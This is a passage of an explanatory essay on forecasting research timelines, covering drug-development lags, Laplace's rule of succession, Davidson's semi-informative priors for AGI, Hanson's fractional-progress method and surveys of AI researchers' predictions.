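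This pattern suggests that new drugs mostly have to wait for the science to mature, which may help explain Potter's long waits in medicine. A judge can easily see that chemists could have made a substance decades earlier, but may overlook how little anyone then knew about its effects on the body. But McNamee and colleagues caution that they had no failed drugs for comparison and cannot show that mature science causes success.

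They also tested how much the start date matters. An earlier study by Eder and colleagues had counted from the publication that identified a drug's target or its first promising compound. For drugs that appeared in both studies, that publication came an average of 12 years after initiation. *The clinical trials puzzle* uses a third starting point, the discovery of the protein that a drug acts on.

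| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | First paper or patent on the substance | Highly cited study claiming a benefit | Median 24 years |
| McNamee and colleagues | Papers on the target begin to grow exponentially | FDA approval | Median 36 years |
| Eder and colleagues | Paper identifying the target or first promising compound | FDA approval | Median 22 years |
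| *The clinical trials puzzle* | Discovery of the protein | First approval of a drug that acts on it | Average of about 22 years |

The end of the wait can be just as uncertain, especially when success depends on governments. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) traced seven British cases, including the campaign against smoking. A ban on television advertising came 26 years after the first evidence that smoking damages health, and a widespread advertising ban came after 54 years. Widespread smoking bans came 39 years after the first evidence on passive smoking.

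### Findings that led nowhere

All of these lags come from inventions and treatments that eventually arrived, so they have the same survivorship bias as lists of famous conjectures. They don't show how many promising substances never became treatments.

To find that out, researchers have to choose the findings first and then follow them forwards. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did this in an earlier study, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). They picked 101 papers, published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading basic science journals, that clearly stated that the work promised a new treatment or a way to prevent disease. Then they checked what had become of each by October 2002, about 21 years later on average.

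| Outcome by October 2002 | Findings out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licensed for use in patients | 5 |
| Used extensively | 1 |

If all 101 findings had followed the 2008 timetable, between a quarter and a half would have led to a highly cited study by then. Only 19 had led to even one favourable randomised trial, which is much easier to achieve than a highly cited study.

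The annual chance of a finding leading to a licensed medicine was not constant, because findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to lead to one later. Assuming a constant chance, the five licensed findings imply about 0.24% a year and a half-life of nearly 290 years. But most of the other findings had probably been dropped, so we should not expect half of them to become medicines in another 290 years. Findings with an author from industry reached human testing about eight times as fast, which suggests that some of the delay arose because nobody had the money and motive to continue.

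Potter's list has a similar gap, because it contains only inventions made by 1970. Suppose a large group of inventions became possible in 1940 and their true half-life was 50 years. By 1970, people would have made only 34% of them, and the median wait among those would be about 13 years. A historian who studied only the finished inventions would conclude that possible inventions appear almost four times as fast as they really do. This may partly explain why the waits on the list get shorter after 1900, since anything that became possible in 1930 and took sixty years is not on it.

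Forecasting an unreached goal is also hard because the most informative starting dates can be identified only in retrospect. Anyone can look up when people first stated the goal or began serious work on it. But McNamee and colleagues could date a technology's initiation only by fitting a curve to decades of later papers. Similarly, people can tell what the aeroplane needed because they can examine the Wrights' machine, but they can only guess which components are missing for a goal that nobody has reached.

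The records are still useful once a forecaster has made that guess. If the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the last component needed for some invention has just become available, Potter's 64% would give about a 19% chance that the invention appears within 50 years by this route. Components that arrive later would add to that chance. But the 64% applies only to inventions that did appear. If half of all possible inventions never do, the 19% falls to about 10%. Neither the 30% nor the half can be found in these records.

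## How does a past record become a probability for an unsolved problem?

To estimate when a goal will first be reached, a forecaster can use two records: how long similar goals took, and how long people have already tried for this one without success. Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine them. The forecaster chooses a starting probability, called a prior, and lowers it as failures accumulate. The estimate depends heavily on the prior, and the simplest choice works badly for research.

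### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. To assume as little as possible, he took every value of that chance between 0 and 1 to be equally likely at the start. The result is the rule of succession:

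chance that the next trial succeeds = (past successes + 1) / (past trials + 2)

The extra numbers amount to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. They stop a forecaster from becoming certain after a handful of trials. After three sunrises, for example, the chance of a fourth is 4/5. For a goal that has failed n times and never succeeded, the chance is 1/(n + 2), which shrinks with every failure but never reaches zero.

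Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), tried this rule on AGI before rejecting it. His definition of AGI adds that the programs must cost no more than a human doing the same work. He counted each year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth founded AI as a research field, as one trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

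65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That is 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

The rule that gives 20% would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast, and people knew this in 1956. Laplace's rule ignores such knowledge and lowers the probability only as failures accumulate. Its early forecasts also depend on the unit of time. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI in the first decade rises from 91% to 99%, because the first trial gets a 50% chance however short it is.

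A popular rule of thumb is that something that has lasted X years will last about X more. This works only when the time already elapsed is the main evidence. Applied to a month-old building, the rule gives an expected remaining life of about a month, but the lifespans of other buildings are much better evidence.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the repeated trials and made the starting assumptions adjustable. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some knowledge about similar projects but none about how AI works. The prior has four inputs.

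| Input | Meaning | Value in Laplace's rule | Main value for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, 1/N | Chance that the first trial succeeds | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes, v | How firmly the forecaster holds to 1/N as failures accumulate | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | When failures begin to count as evidence | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial | The unit of research effort | One year | One year, or a 1% increase in researcher-years or computing power |

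Virtual successes extend Laplace's idea of an imaginary record. A forecaster with v virtual successes reasons as if they had already seen v successes in vN trials, a success rate of 1/N. After n real failures, the record is v successes in vN + n trials, so the chance that the next trial succeeds is

v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century of research fails. With one virtual success, the annual chance falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, and with 0.1, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson finds the updates with ten and 0.1 unreasonable. If the annual chance really were 1/100, a century of failure would happen 37% of the time, so it should lower the estimate noticeably, but not elevenfold. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

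The estimate falls because each failure makes it more likely that the problem was hard all along. The problem is not getting harder, and its true chance of being solved stays fixed. Similarly, in the earlier example of easy and hard conjectures, those that stayed open for a century were mostly the hard ones.

When v = 1, the forecast for any future period has a simple formula. The chance that the next trial fails is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). To find the chance of m failures in a row, multiply m of these fractions together, raising n by one each time. The terms cancel as they did for Laplace's rule, leaving (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m), and subtracting this from one gives

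chance of success within the next m trials = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

For AGI by the end of 2036, n is 64 and m is 16.

| First-trial probability | Calculation | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 16 / (1 + 64 + 16) | 20% |
| 1/100 | 16 / (99 + 64 + 16) | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 16 / (299 + 64 + 16) | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 16 / (999 + 64 + 16) | 1.5% |

Before any failures, a first-trial probability of 1/N also implies a median wait of N − 1 trials, so choosing 1/300 in 1956 means predicting a median wait of 299 years. After 64 failures, the median remaining wait rises to 363 years. The forecast gives a 3% chance that the goal takes more than 10,000 years. That probability would be practically zero if the forecaster knew for certain that the annual chance of success was 1/300.

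### Finding a first-trial probability

A reference class can supply the first-trial probability. If similar goals suggest a probability q of success within the first m years, rearranging the formula gives N = 1 + m(1 − q)/q. For example, a 25% chance within a century gives N = 301. Davidson chose four classes because he could get a number from each, and he considers the arguments from all four fairly weak.

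He gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. His supplement *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* lists 11 past achievements that took a median of 75 years. The times range from about two decades for nuclear power to 148 years for the steam engine. The steam engine's time is counted from the first commercial engine in 1712 until steam generated 80% of the power used in the United States. The list also includes the periodic table, antibiotics and the path from powered flight to the Moon landing.

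The dates on this list are as debatable as those of the aeroplane in the previous section. The solar panel's 136 years end in 2017, when panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity, but someone else could have chosen a different share as the endpoint. The list also records how far technologies had come after several decades, which is different from how long it takes to reach a goal stated in advance. For example, nobody in 1712 was trying to power the United States with steam.

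All 11 efforts also succeeded. At face value, they suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. Davidson divided the lower figure by three, mainly to allow for failed projects missing from the list, to get a conservative estimate of 1/300. The factor of three is a guess, but the medical findings in the previous section offer a rough check, because that study's cases were chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Five of 101 promising findings led to a licensed treatment within about 21 years, which gives about 1/400 when put into the formula. Drug research may be a poor guide to AI, but the check suggests that a large discount for survivorship is sensible.

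His second class, technologies that scientists were attempting in 2020, caps the first-trial probability. If we assign a goal a decent chance merely because a research field is pursuing it, we must do the same for many other goals, and together they could imply an absurd number of breakthroughs. Davidson assumed that scientists were attempting ten transformative technologies and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within a decade. He concluded that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. If he expected fewer than 0.25 to arrive, the cap would be 1/300. If all ten efforts began in 1956, the formula gives similar numbers, with about 0.6 expected arrivals for a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 0.3 for 1/300.

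Past technologies that transformed work and society give another upper limit on the annual chance of AGI. Davidson counted two such changes in 10,000 years, the Neolithic Revolution, which brought farming, and the Industrial Revolution. That rate alone would suggest an annual chance of only 1/5,000. But technology advances much faster now, so he assumed that a transformation is more likely in years with more technological progress, which raised the figure to 1/130. AGI must be less likely than this because it is only one of the possible transformations. Because there are only two past cases, adding or removing one would change the limit considerably.

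The fourth class is mathematical conjectures, for which the survival curve from AI Impacts gives an annual chance of success of about 1/170. Davidson considers this class to have the best data of the four but to be the least relevant, since proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. The conjectures' annual chance stayed roughly constant as they aged, but his method lowers the chance after each year of failure. Keeping it at 1/170 would give a 9% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036, compared with 6% under his method.

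The table's last column shows the weight Davidson gives each class in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary of the work. The chances by 2036 come from the formula.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies a field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; conservative estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4%, 12% | Most |
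| Transformative technologies | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Some |
| Technologies scientists were attempting in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 9%, or below 4% | Little |
| Mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least |

Davidson did not combine these with a formula. He settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and a best guess of 1/300, and said others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

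### Which inputs matter most

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than the start date or the number of virtual successes. This table starts from the central case of 4.2% and changes one input at a time, with calendar years as trials.

| Input | Values tried | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 to 1/100 | 1.5% to 8.9% |
| First-trial probability, wider range | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
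| Start date | 1945 to 2000 | 4.1% to 4.8% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 3.6% to 4.2% |
| Virtual successes, wider range | 0.1 to 10 | 1.6% to 5.1% |

The start date in 2000 is roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as Davidson attributes to a human brain. Moving the start there removes 44 of the 64 failures but barely changes the forecast. If the expected wait was about 300 years, even 64 years of failure only lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. Start dates and virtual successes determine how much the failures count, so they matter little when the failures were expected.

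A very early start date seems to be an exception. Counting from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, cuts the chance to 0.2%, but this treats a Bronze Age year as equal to a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 were equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance by 2036 was about 3%.

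Changing one input at a time understates the range of results, as it did in the toy model of researchers and workload. In the central case, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the failures since 1956 lower the estimate more, so the same change raises it from 12% to 19%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research involved far more people and computing power in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore repeated the analysis, defining each trial as an amount of research effort instead of a year.

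In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. This version uses percentages because even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would need is uncertain, and because an economic model in which ideas may become harder to find supports them. With this unit, a field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more.

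Research in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so Davidson took that as typical. For AI he used 11%, based on the growth in published papers. Each calendar year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half typical years. The 64 years of failure become 160, the next 16 become 40, and the formula gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. The forecast only doubles because faster growth raises the number of past failures as well as the number of future chances.

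His sources put the growth rate of AI research between 3% and 21%, which would give a chance between 3% and 11%. If 8.6% is typical for a young field, the central estimate is 5%. The growth rates can be measured in principle, but choosing which ones to compare takes judgement.

In the other version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare computing with research, Davidson used OpenAI's estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled in that period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computing.

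He counted doublings of computing from the amount one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 computing was 100 billion times cheaper, and developers had spent about $4.6 million on the largest system, OpenAI's GPT-3. That makes 59 doublings, equivalent to about 193 years of typical research. For 2036 he assumed that prices would fall another hundredfold and that spending on the largest system would reach either $100 million or $100 billion. With $100 million of spending, the growth in computing adds the equivalent of 37 typical years and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7%, or 69 years and 12% with $100 billion.

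These average about 10%. Davidson's central estimate for computing is 15% because he also averaged in three other approaches, which gave between 12% and 22%. Those approaches use estimates of the computing done by a human brain in 30 years or by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. He acknowledges that they depart somewhat from the spirit of the method, since they rely on claims about what AGI would require. Part of the rise from 4% to 15% therefore comes from the inside view.

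### Combining the estimates

Davidson averaged the different versions after reweighting them by how well each had predicted the failures up to 2020. For example, a forecaster who starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 would reweight each in proportion to the chance it gave to 64 failures in a row. For a first-trial probability of 1/N, that chance is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + 64).

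| First-trial probability | Starting weight | Chance of 64 failures | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

Adjusting the starting weights lowers the average chance by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%, because the failures were very unlikely under the most optimistic version, so it now gets less weight.

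The same adjustment applies to the possibility that AGI is impossible. If a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of impossibility and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 20% should rise to 23% by 2020. Allowing for impossibility lowers their chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the same 20% rises to 67%, because AGI would probably have arrived already if it were possible. This forecaster's chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%, slightly lower than the 6.3% for somebody who started at 1/100. Davidson treats such large changes as a reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

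His final estimates combine several inputs that all push in the same direction.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on late start dates | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
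| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson set the weights by intuition. He considers the low and high cases quite extreme, and does not state a probability that the right answer lies between them. The failures since 1956 have very little effect on the low estimate, because a starting probability of 1/1000 was already pessimistic before the research began. The decades of failure are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that AGI is far off. In this model, the failures alone cannot justify a probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%.

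### Objections and replies

Research does not come in trials, but Davidson argues that any unit of time can serve as one, because the unit makes no difference if the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability to match it. Suppose the chance of success in the first century is 25%. With years as trials, N is 301 and the chance by 2036 is 16/380, or 4.2%. With months, N is 3,601 and the chance is 192/4,560, which is the same. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely success was within some long period, which is a meaningful question even though research has no natural first trial.

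This reply covers switching from years to months, but it does not help us choose between years, researchers and computing power, where the central estimates range from 4% to 15%.

A more serious objection is that the chance of success was never constant. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked on an electric light bulb for centuries and failed, because they lacked the materials and the theory. An invention's chances stay near zero until the prerequisites exist, then rise steeply. Davidson's basic model has the opposite pattern, with AGI more likely to arrive in 1957 than in any later year.

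He agrees that this is unrealistic, and he tested how much it matters. In one alternative, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability. If there are two, each at 1/100, the chance that both succeed in the first year is 1 in 10,000, but the chance that both succeed within a century is 25%, about the same as for a single goal at 1/300. Given that at least one was missing in 2020, the chance that researchers complete both by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 4.2% in the basic model. With a hundred achievements, it is 6.9%.

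In a sequential model, researchers have to complete the steps one after another, so early success is even less likely. With ten steps, the annual chance of success overtakes the basic model's after about 50 years, and the two stay within a factor of two from then on.

Davidson argues in an appendix that repeated trials are only one way to produce a curve showing how likely AGI is to arrive at each point in time. The probability that it arrives between 2020 and 2036 is the area under that part of the curve, which depends mostly on how hard AGI seemed at the start, how much the failures count and how fast effort grows. Davidson expects that changing the shape of the curve while keeping those judgements would change the answer by less than a factor of two. He admits that the argument is not conclusive and lists several families of curves that he did not test.

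His method also cannot represent a belief that AGI will almost certainly exist by a certain point, such as when computing reaches the amount used by evolution. Its long tail leaves too much probability beyond any such point, unless the forecaster makes success implausibly likely at the beginning. For that belief he recommends a different curve, which assigns equal probability to each tenfold increase in computing and gives a 15% or 29% chance of AGI by 2036, depending on spending.

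The basic and multi-step models agree closely when the forecaster knows only that AGI did not exist in 2020, so that a single step might remain. Suppose instead that three independent achievements were still missing, and that researchers had worked on all three since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous starting chance of 50%, each has a 20% chance of success by 2036, so the chance of all three is 0.8%. Full independence is an extreme assumption, since a field that had already completed 997 of 1,000 tasks would probably find the last three easier. Still, knowing roughly how many steps remain can change the estimate far more than choosing a different curve.

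The choice of reference classes is also subjective. Davidson's reviewers suggested hard business problems, the time from an invention's conception to its realisation, and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) stresses that this choice makes a very big difference to the conclusions. Davidson accepts this and argues that several weak comparisons are better than one or none. That is a fair defence of using reference classes, but it does not make the 1/300 figure better supported. Without the threefold discount for missing failures, he could have defended 1/100, which more than doubles the chance by 2036. To check whether the method's probabilities are well calibrated, he suggested testing it on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he left this for future work.

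### What the method leaves out

Davidson imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 and received one update a year. The update includes the number of researchers, the amount of computing and whether AGI exists. Davidson left out what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what AI researchers expect, to provide a starting point that people could then adjust.

In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term forecasts too high, because AI systems were nowhere near as capable as AGI. He suggested that readers who could rule out AGI before 2025 treat the years up to then as further failures, which lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

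With calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell over those years from 4.2% to 2.6%. By the end of 2026 there had been 70 failures, and only ten years remained. With researcher-years as trials and the same growth rate, the chance fell from 8% to 5%. Meanwhile, AI systems went from being unable to do research mathematics to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis. The isolated forecaster would have become less confident in AGI every year, because a year that ends without AGI counts as a failure whatever else happened in it.

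The mathematical results also show that the chance of solving a problem in a given year can rise sharply when tools improve. Counting trials by increases in computing power accounts for some of this, since a year with a larger increase contains more trials. But each trial still has the same chance of success, and each failure lowers the estimate of that chance for the next trial.

People who can take AI's progress into account give much higher probabilities than the calendar-year model. In spring 2026, the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert implied roughly a 20% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2039 that AGI exists, compared with about 3% from the model. The definitions of AGI differ, and the panel could be wrong, but much of the gap probably comes from evidence that Davidson's method excludes. He says his method is less useful when people can measure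 how close they are to a goal and how fast they are approaching it, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip.

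## Can researchers judge how far their field has come and when it will arrive?

Unlike Davidson's isolated forecaster, who knows nothing about how well AI systems work, AI researchers know a great deal about it. Surveys are meant to turn their knowledge into dates. In some, researchers estimate how much of the distance to human ability their field has already covered, and a date is extrapolated from their answers. In others, they estimate the date directly.

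### Hanson's fractional progress method

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the extrapolation in 2012. He asks experts who have worked in a subfield of AI for at least 20 years what fraction of the way to human-level ability it has come in that time. If a subfield covered a fraction f in t years and keeps the same pace, then

total time = t / f

and the remaining wait is t/f − t. For the areas he knew best, which involved probability, Hanson guessed 5–10% in 20 years with no noticeable acceleration. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) quotes his conclusion that there was probably "at least a century to go", and maybe many centuries.

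| Progress in 20 years | Total time | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 years | 1,980 years |
| 5% | 400 years | 380 years |
| 10% | 200 years | 180 years |
| 20% | 100 years | 80 years |
| 50% | 40 years | 20 years |

The formula divides by the fraction of the way a field has come, so a small error in that fraction changes the forecast much more when the fraction is small. Few people could say with confidence whether their field has come 5% or 10% of the way, but the two estimates give forecasts 200 years apart. Estimates of 50% and 55% give forecasts less than four years apart.

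Hanson asked about 15 experts his question between 2012 and 2017. Their answers, listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning. Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing in 2013, and Henry Kautz said 10% for language in 2016, which implies twice the total time for much the same subject. Thore Husfeldt gave less than 0.5% for explanations humans can understand, which implies a total of more than 4,000 years. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction, finding solutions that obey a set of rules, had passed human level 20 years earlier.

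AI Impacts calculated a median wait of 372 years from 2020, or until 2392. Someone who answered in 2012 that the field had come 5% of the way in 20 years would produce exactly this number, since 400 years minus the 20 already worked and the 8 between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372. The date therefore looks precise but comes from a round number, and the respondent could easily have answered 10%, which would have given a wait of 172 years.

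### Why newer researchers implied shorter waits

AI Impacts included a similar question in its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest and said how long they had worked there. They then estimated how far the area had moved since they joined, as a share of the distance that had then remained to human-level ability. The median implied wait was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of Hanson's figure.

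Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field, so AI Impacts split the 2016 answers by experience.

| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
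| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |

Experience seems to explain part of the difference between the surveys, although the 142 years come from only eight people.

Acceleration could produce this pattern even if everyone judged progress correctly. Suppose a field covered 0.25% of the total distance to its goal each year for 15 years, then 2% each year for five. A researcher who worked in it for all 20 years saw it cover 13.75% of the distance, which implies another 125 years at that average pace. A colleague who joined five years ago saw it cover about 10% of the distance that remained then, which implies another 43 years. The newcomer's forecast is right if the recent pace continues, and the veteran's is right if progress falls back to its 20-year average. If progress keeps accelerating, both forecasts are too long.

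Most researchers report that progress has accelerated. In 2016, 67% said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 10% said the first half had been faster. Hanson recorded nine experts' views on this. Four saw progress speeding up, three saw a steady pace and two saw it slowing down.

The answers may also reflect how people remember and describe progress. AI Impacts suggests that less experienced researchers may overestimate the significance of recent advances. Somebody with 20 years in the field whose answer implied a wait of 142 years must have said about 12%, while somebody with five years whose answer implied 24 must have said about 15%. These fractions are nearly the same, although one covers four times as many years. Perhaps nearly all the progress was recent, or people choose a modest-sounding fraction without adjusting it much for the length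 of their careers.

Later evidence suggests that experienced researchers do not expect the 142-year wait. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked researchers in 2023 for dates directly, and time in the field made no significant difference to the answers. The respondents were mostly different people from those surveyed seven years earlier, but if experienced researchers expected a much longer wait, the 2023 answers should have shown it.

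The estimates from Hanson's experts implied 372 years, while those from the 2016 veterans implied 142. Seniority cannot explain the gap, because both groups had at least 20 years' experience. The choice of subfields may matter more. Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named. Machine learning researchers may have worked in the faster-moving parts of AI, and some of the slower parts could turn out to be necessary. Both groups were so small that chance could also account for much of the gap.

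### What a fraction of the way means

To get a date for AI as a whole, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI will arrive when the median subfield reaches human level. But if every subfield is necessary, human-level AI will arrive only when the slowest one reaches human level, and Hanson's list would imply that this takes thousands of years. If instead one general method can do the work of all the others, it could succeed while most subfields are still far from human level by their own methods. Grace and colleagues accept that no particular share of subfields corresponds to human-level AI.

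The 2016 answers were also inconsistent on this point. Answers from people who gave their area as machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a median of 32 years to human-level performance, while answers from those who named narrower areas implied 44. If human-level machine learning requires human-level performance in each of its areas, the whole field should not get there before a typical area does.

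A more basic difficulty is that nobody has defined the scale for measuring progress. Suppose engineers want to make a chip 1,024 times faster and can double its speed every two years, so the job takes 20 years. After ten years, the chip is 32 times faster. The engineers have made only 3% of the progress they need if it is measured in speed, and Hanson's formula then gives a total of 330 years. They are halfway if progress is measured in doublings, and the formula correctly gives 20. An AI researcher who says "5%" could be using either scale or neither.

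Extrapolating from the past 20 years also assumes that computing will keep growing as it did in that period. On Davidson's figures, computing became 100 billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, or about 2,700 times cheaper every 20 years. Another 372 years at that rate would make it about 10^64 times cheaper, which is almost certainly more than is physically possible, so the trend can't last as long as the method requires. Progress may slow when computing stops getting cheaper, which would make the wait even longer. Or human-level AI may need far less computing than the extrapolation implies, in which case the last 90% of the distance should take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%. The acceleration that most researchers report fits the second possibility better. Somebody who thinks AI is held back by missing ideas could still defend a long wait, but would need a reason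 to expect those ideas to arrive at a constant rate.

Grace and colleagues repeated the question in 2023 and got a median of 19 years. This was close to the 24 years that researchers gave when asked directly how long it would take for machines to outperform humans at every task. In 2016, both methods had given 2056. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same researchers answered both kinds of question, so a mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress could affect both estimates.

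### Asking for a date

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier direct poll of AI experts, from 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The 2023 survey was the largest of AI researchers up to then, with 2,778 respondents who had published at one of six leading venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues had also asked both questions in 2022.

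| Milestone | Chance | Date in 2022 survey | Date in 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task | 50% | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 10% | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation | 50% | 2164 | 2116 |

The median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2022 and 2023 surveys were little more than a year apart, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The 2023 survey covered researchers from more venues, but this does not explain the shift, because those from the two venues surveyed in 2022 gave very similar answers to everyone else.

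Within a year, experts brought forward their forecast for when AI will be able to do all human tasks by 13 years. Their forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay, moved closer by an average of only one year. The forecast for all human tasks therefore probably depends more on a general impression of AI than on a count of what remains to be done.

### How the wording changes the date

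The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is even larger than the shift between surveys. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the median dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the dates for occupations should not include the time employers need to adopt the machines.

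Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but the survey's preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), offers several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought machines would take over last. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have considered physical work for the question about occupations but not for the one about tasks, or taken adoption into account despite instructions to ignore it.

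The form of the question also affects the answers. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied the years, for example how long it would take to reach a 50% chance. The other half received fixed years and supplied the probabilities. A person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both, but the groups differed widely. For every task, the combined median was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years.

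*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the survey answers before any curve fitting. The median respondent asked about fixed probabilities gave 20 years for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task. The median respondent asked about fixed years gave only a 30% chance within 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The 2047 date therefore combines two groups' differing answers, and asking only one form of the question would have produced a different date.

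Researchers must also choose how to combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the probabilities for each year. Averaging can produce a forecast that hardly anyone holds. If six people out of ten think full automation by 2100 is almost impossible and four think it is almost certain, the average is about 40% and the median is close to zero. The actual answers about occupations were distributed somewhat like this, with clusters near 0% and 100% for the years 2080 and 2100.

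Adamczewski used medians instead, and treated tasks and occupations as two wordings of the same question. This gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of individual forecasts ran from 1% to 60%. He thinks showing this disagreement matters more than the choice of averaging method, and is unsure whether the median is better than the mean. The case for combining the two questions is stronger, because readers who see two dates can pick the one they prefer. He found that seven of 20 articles citing the survey reported at least one of the two results. Six gave only the earlier forecast, for tasks, and one gave both.

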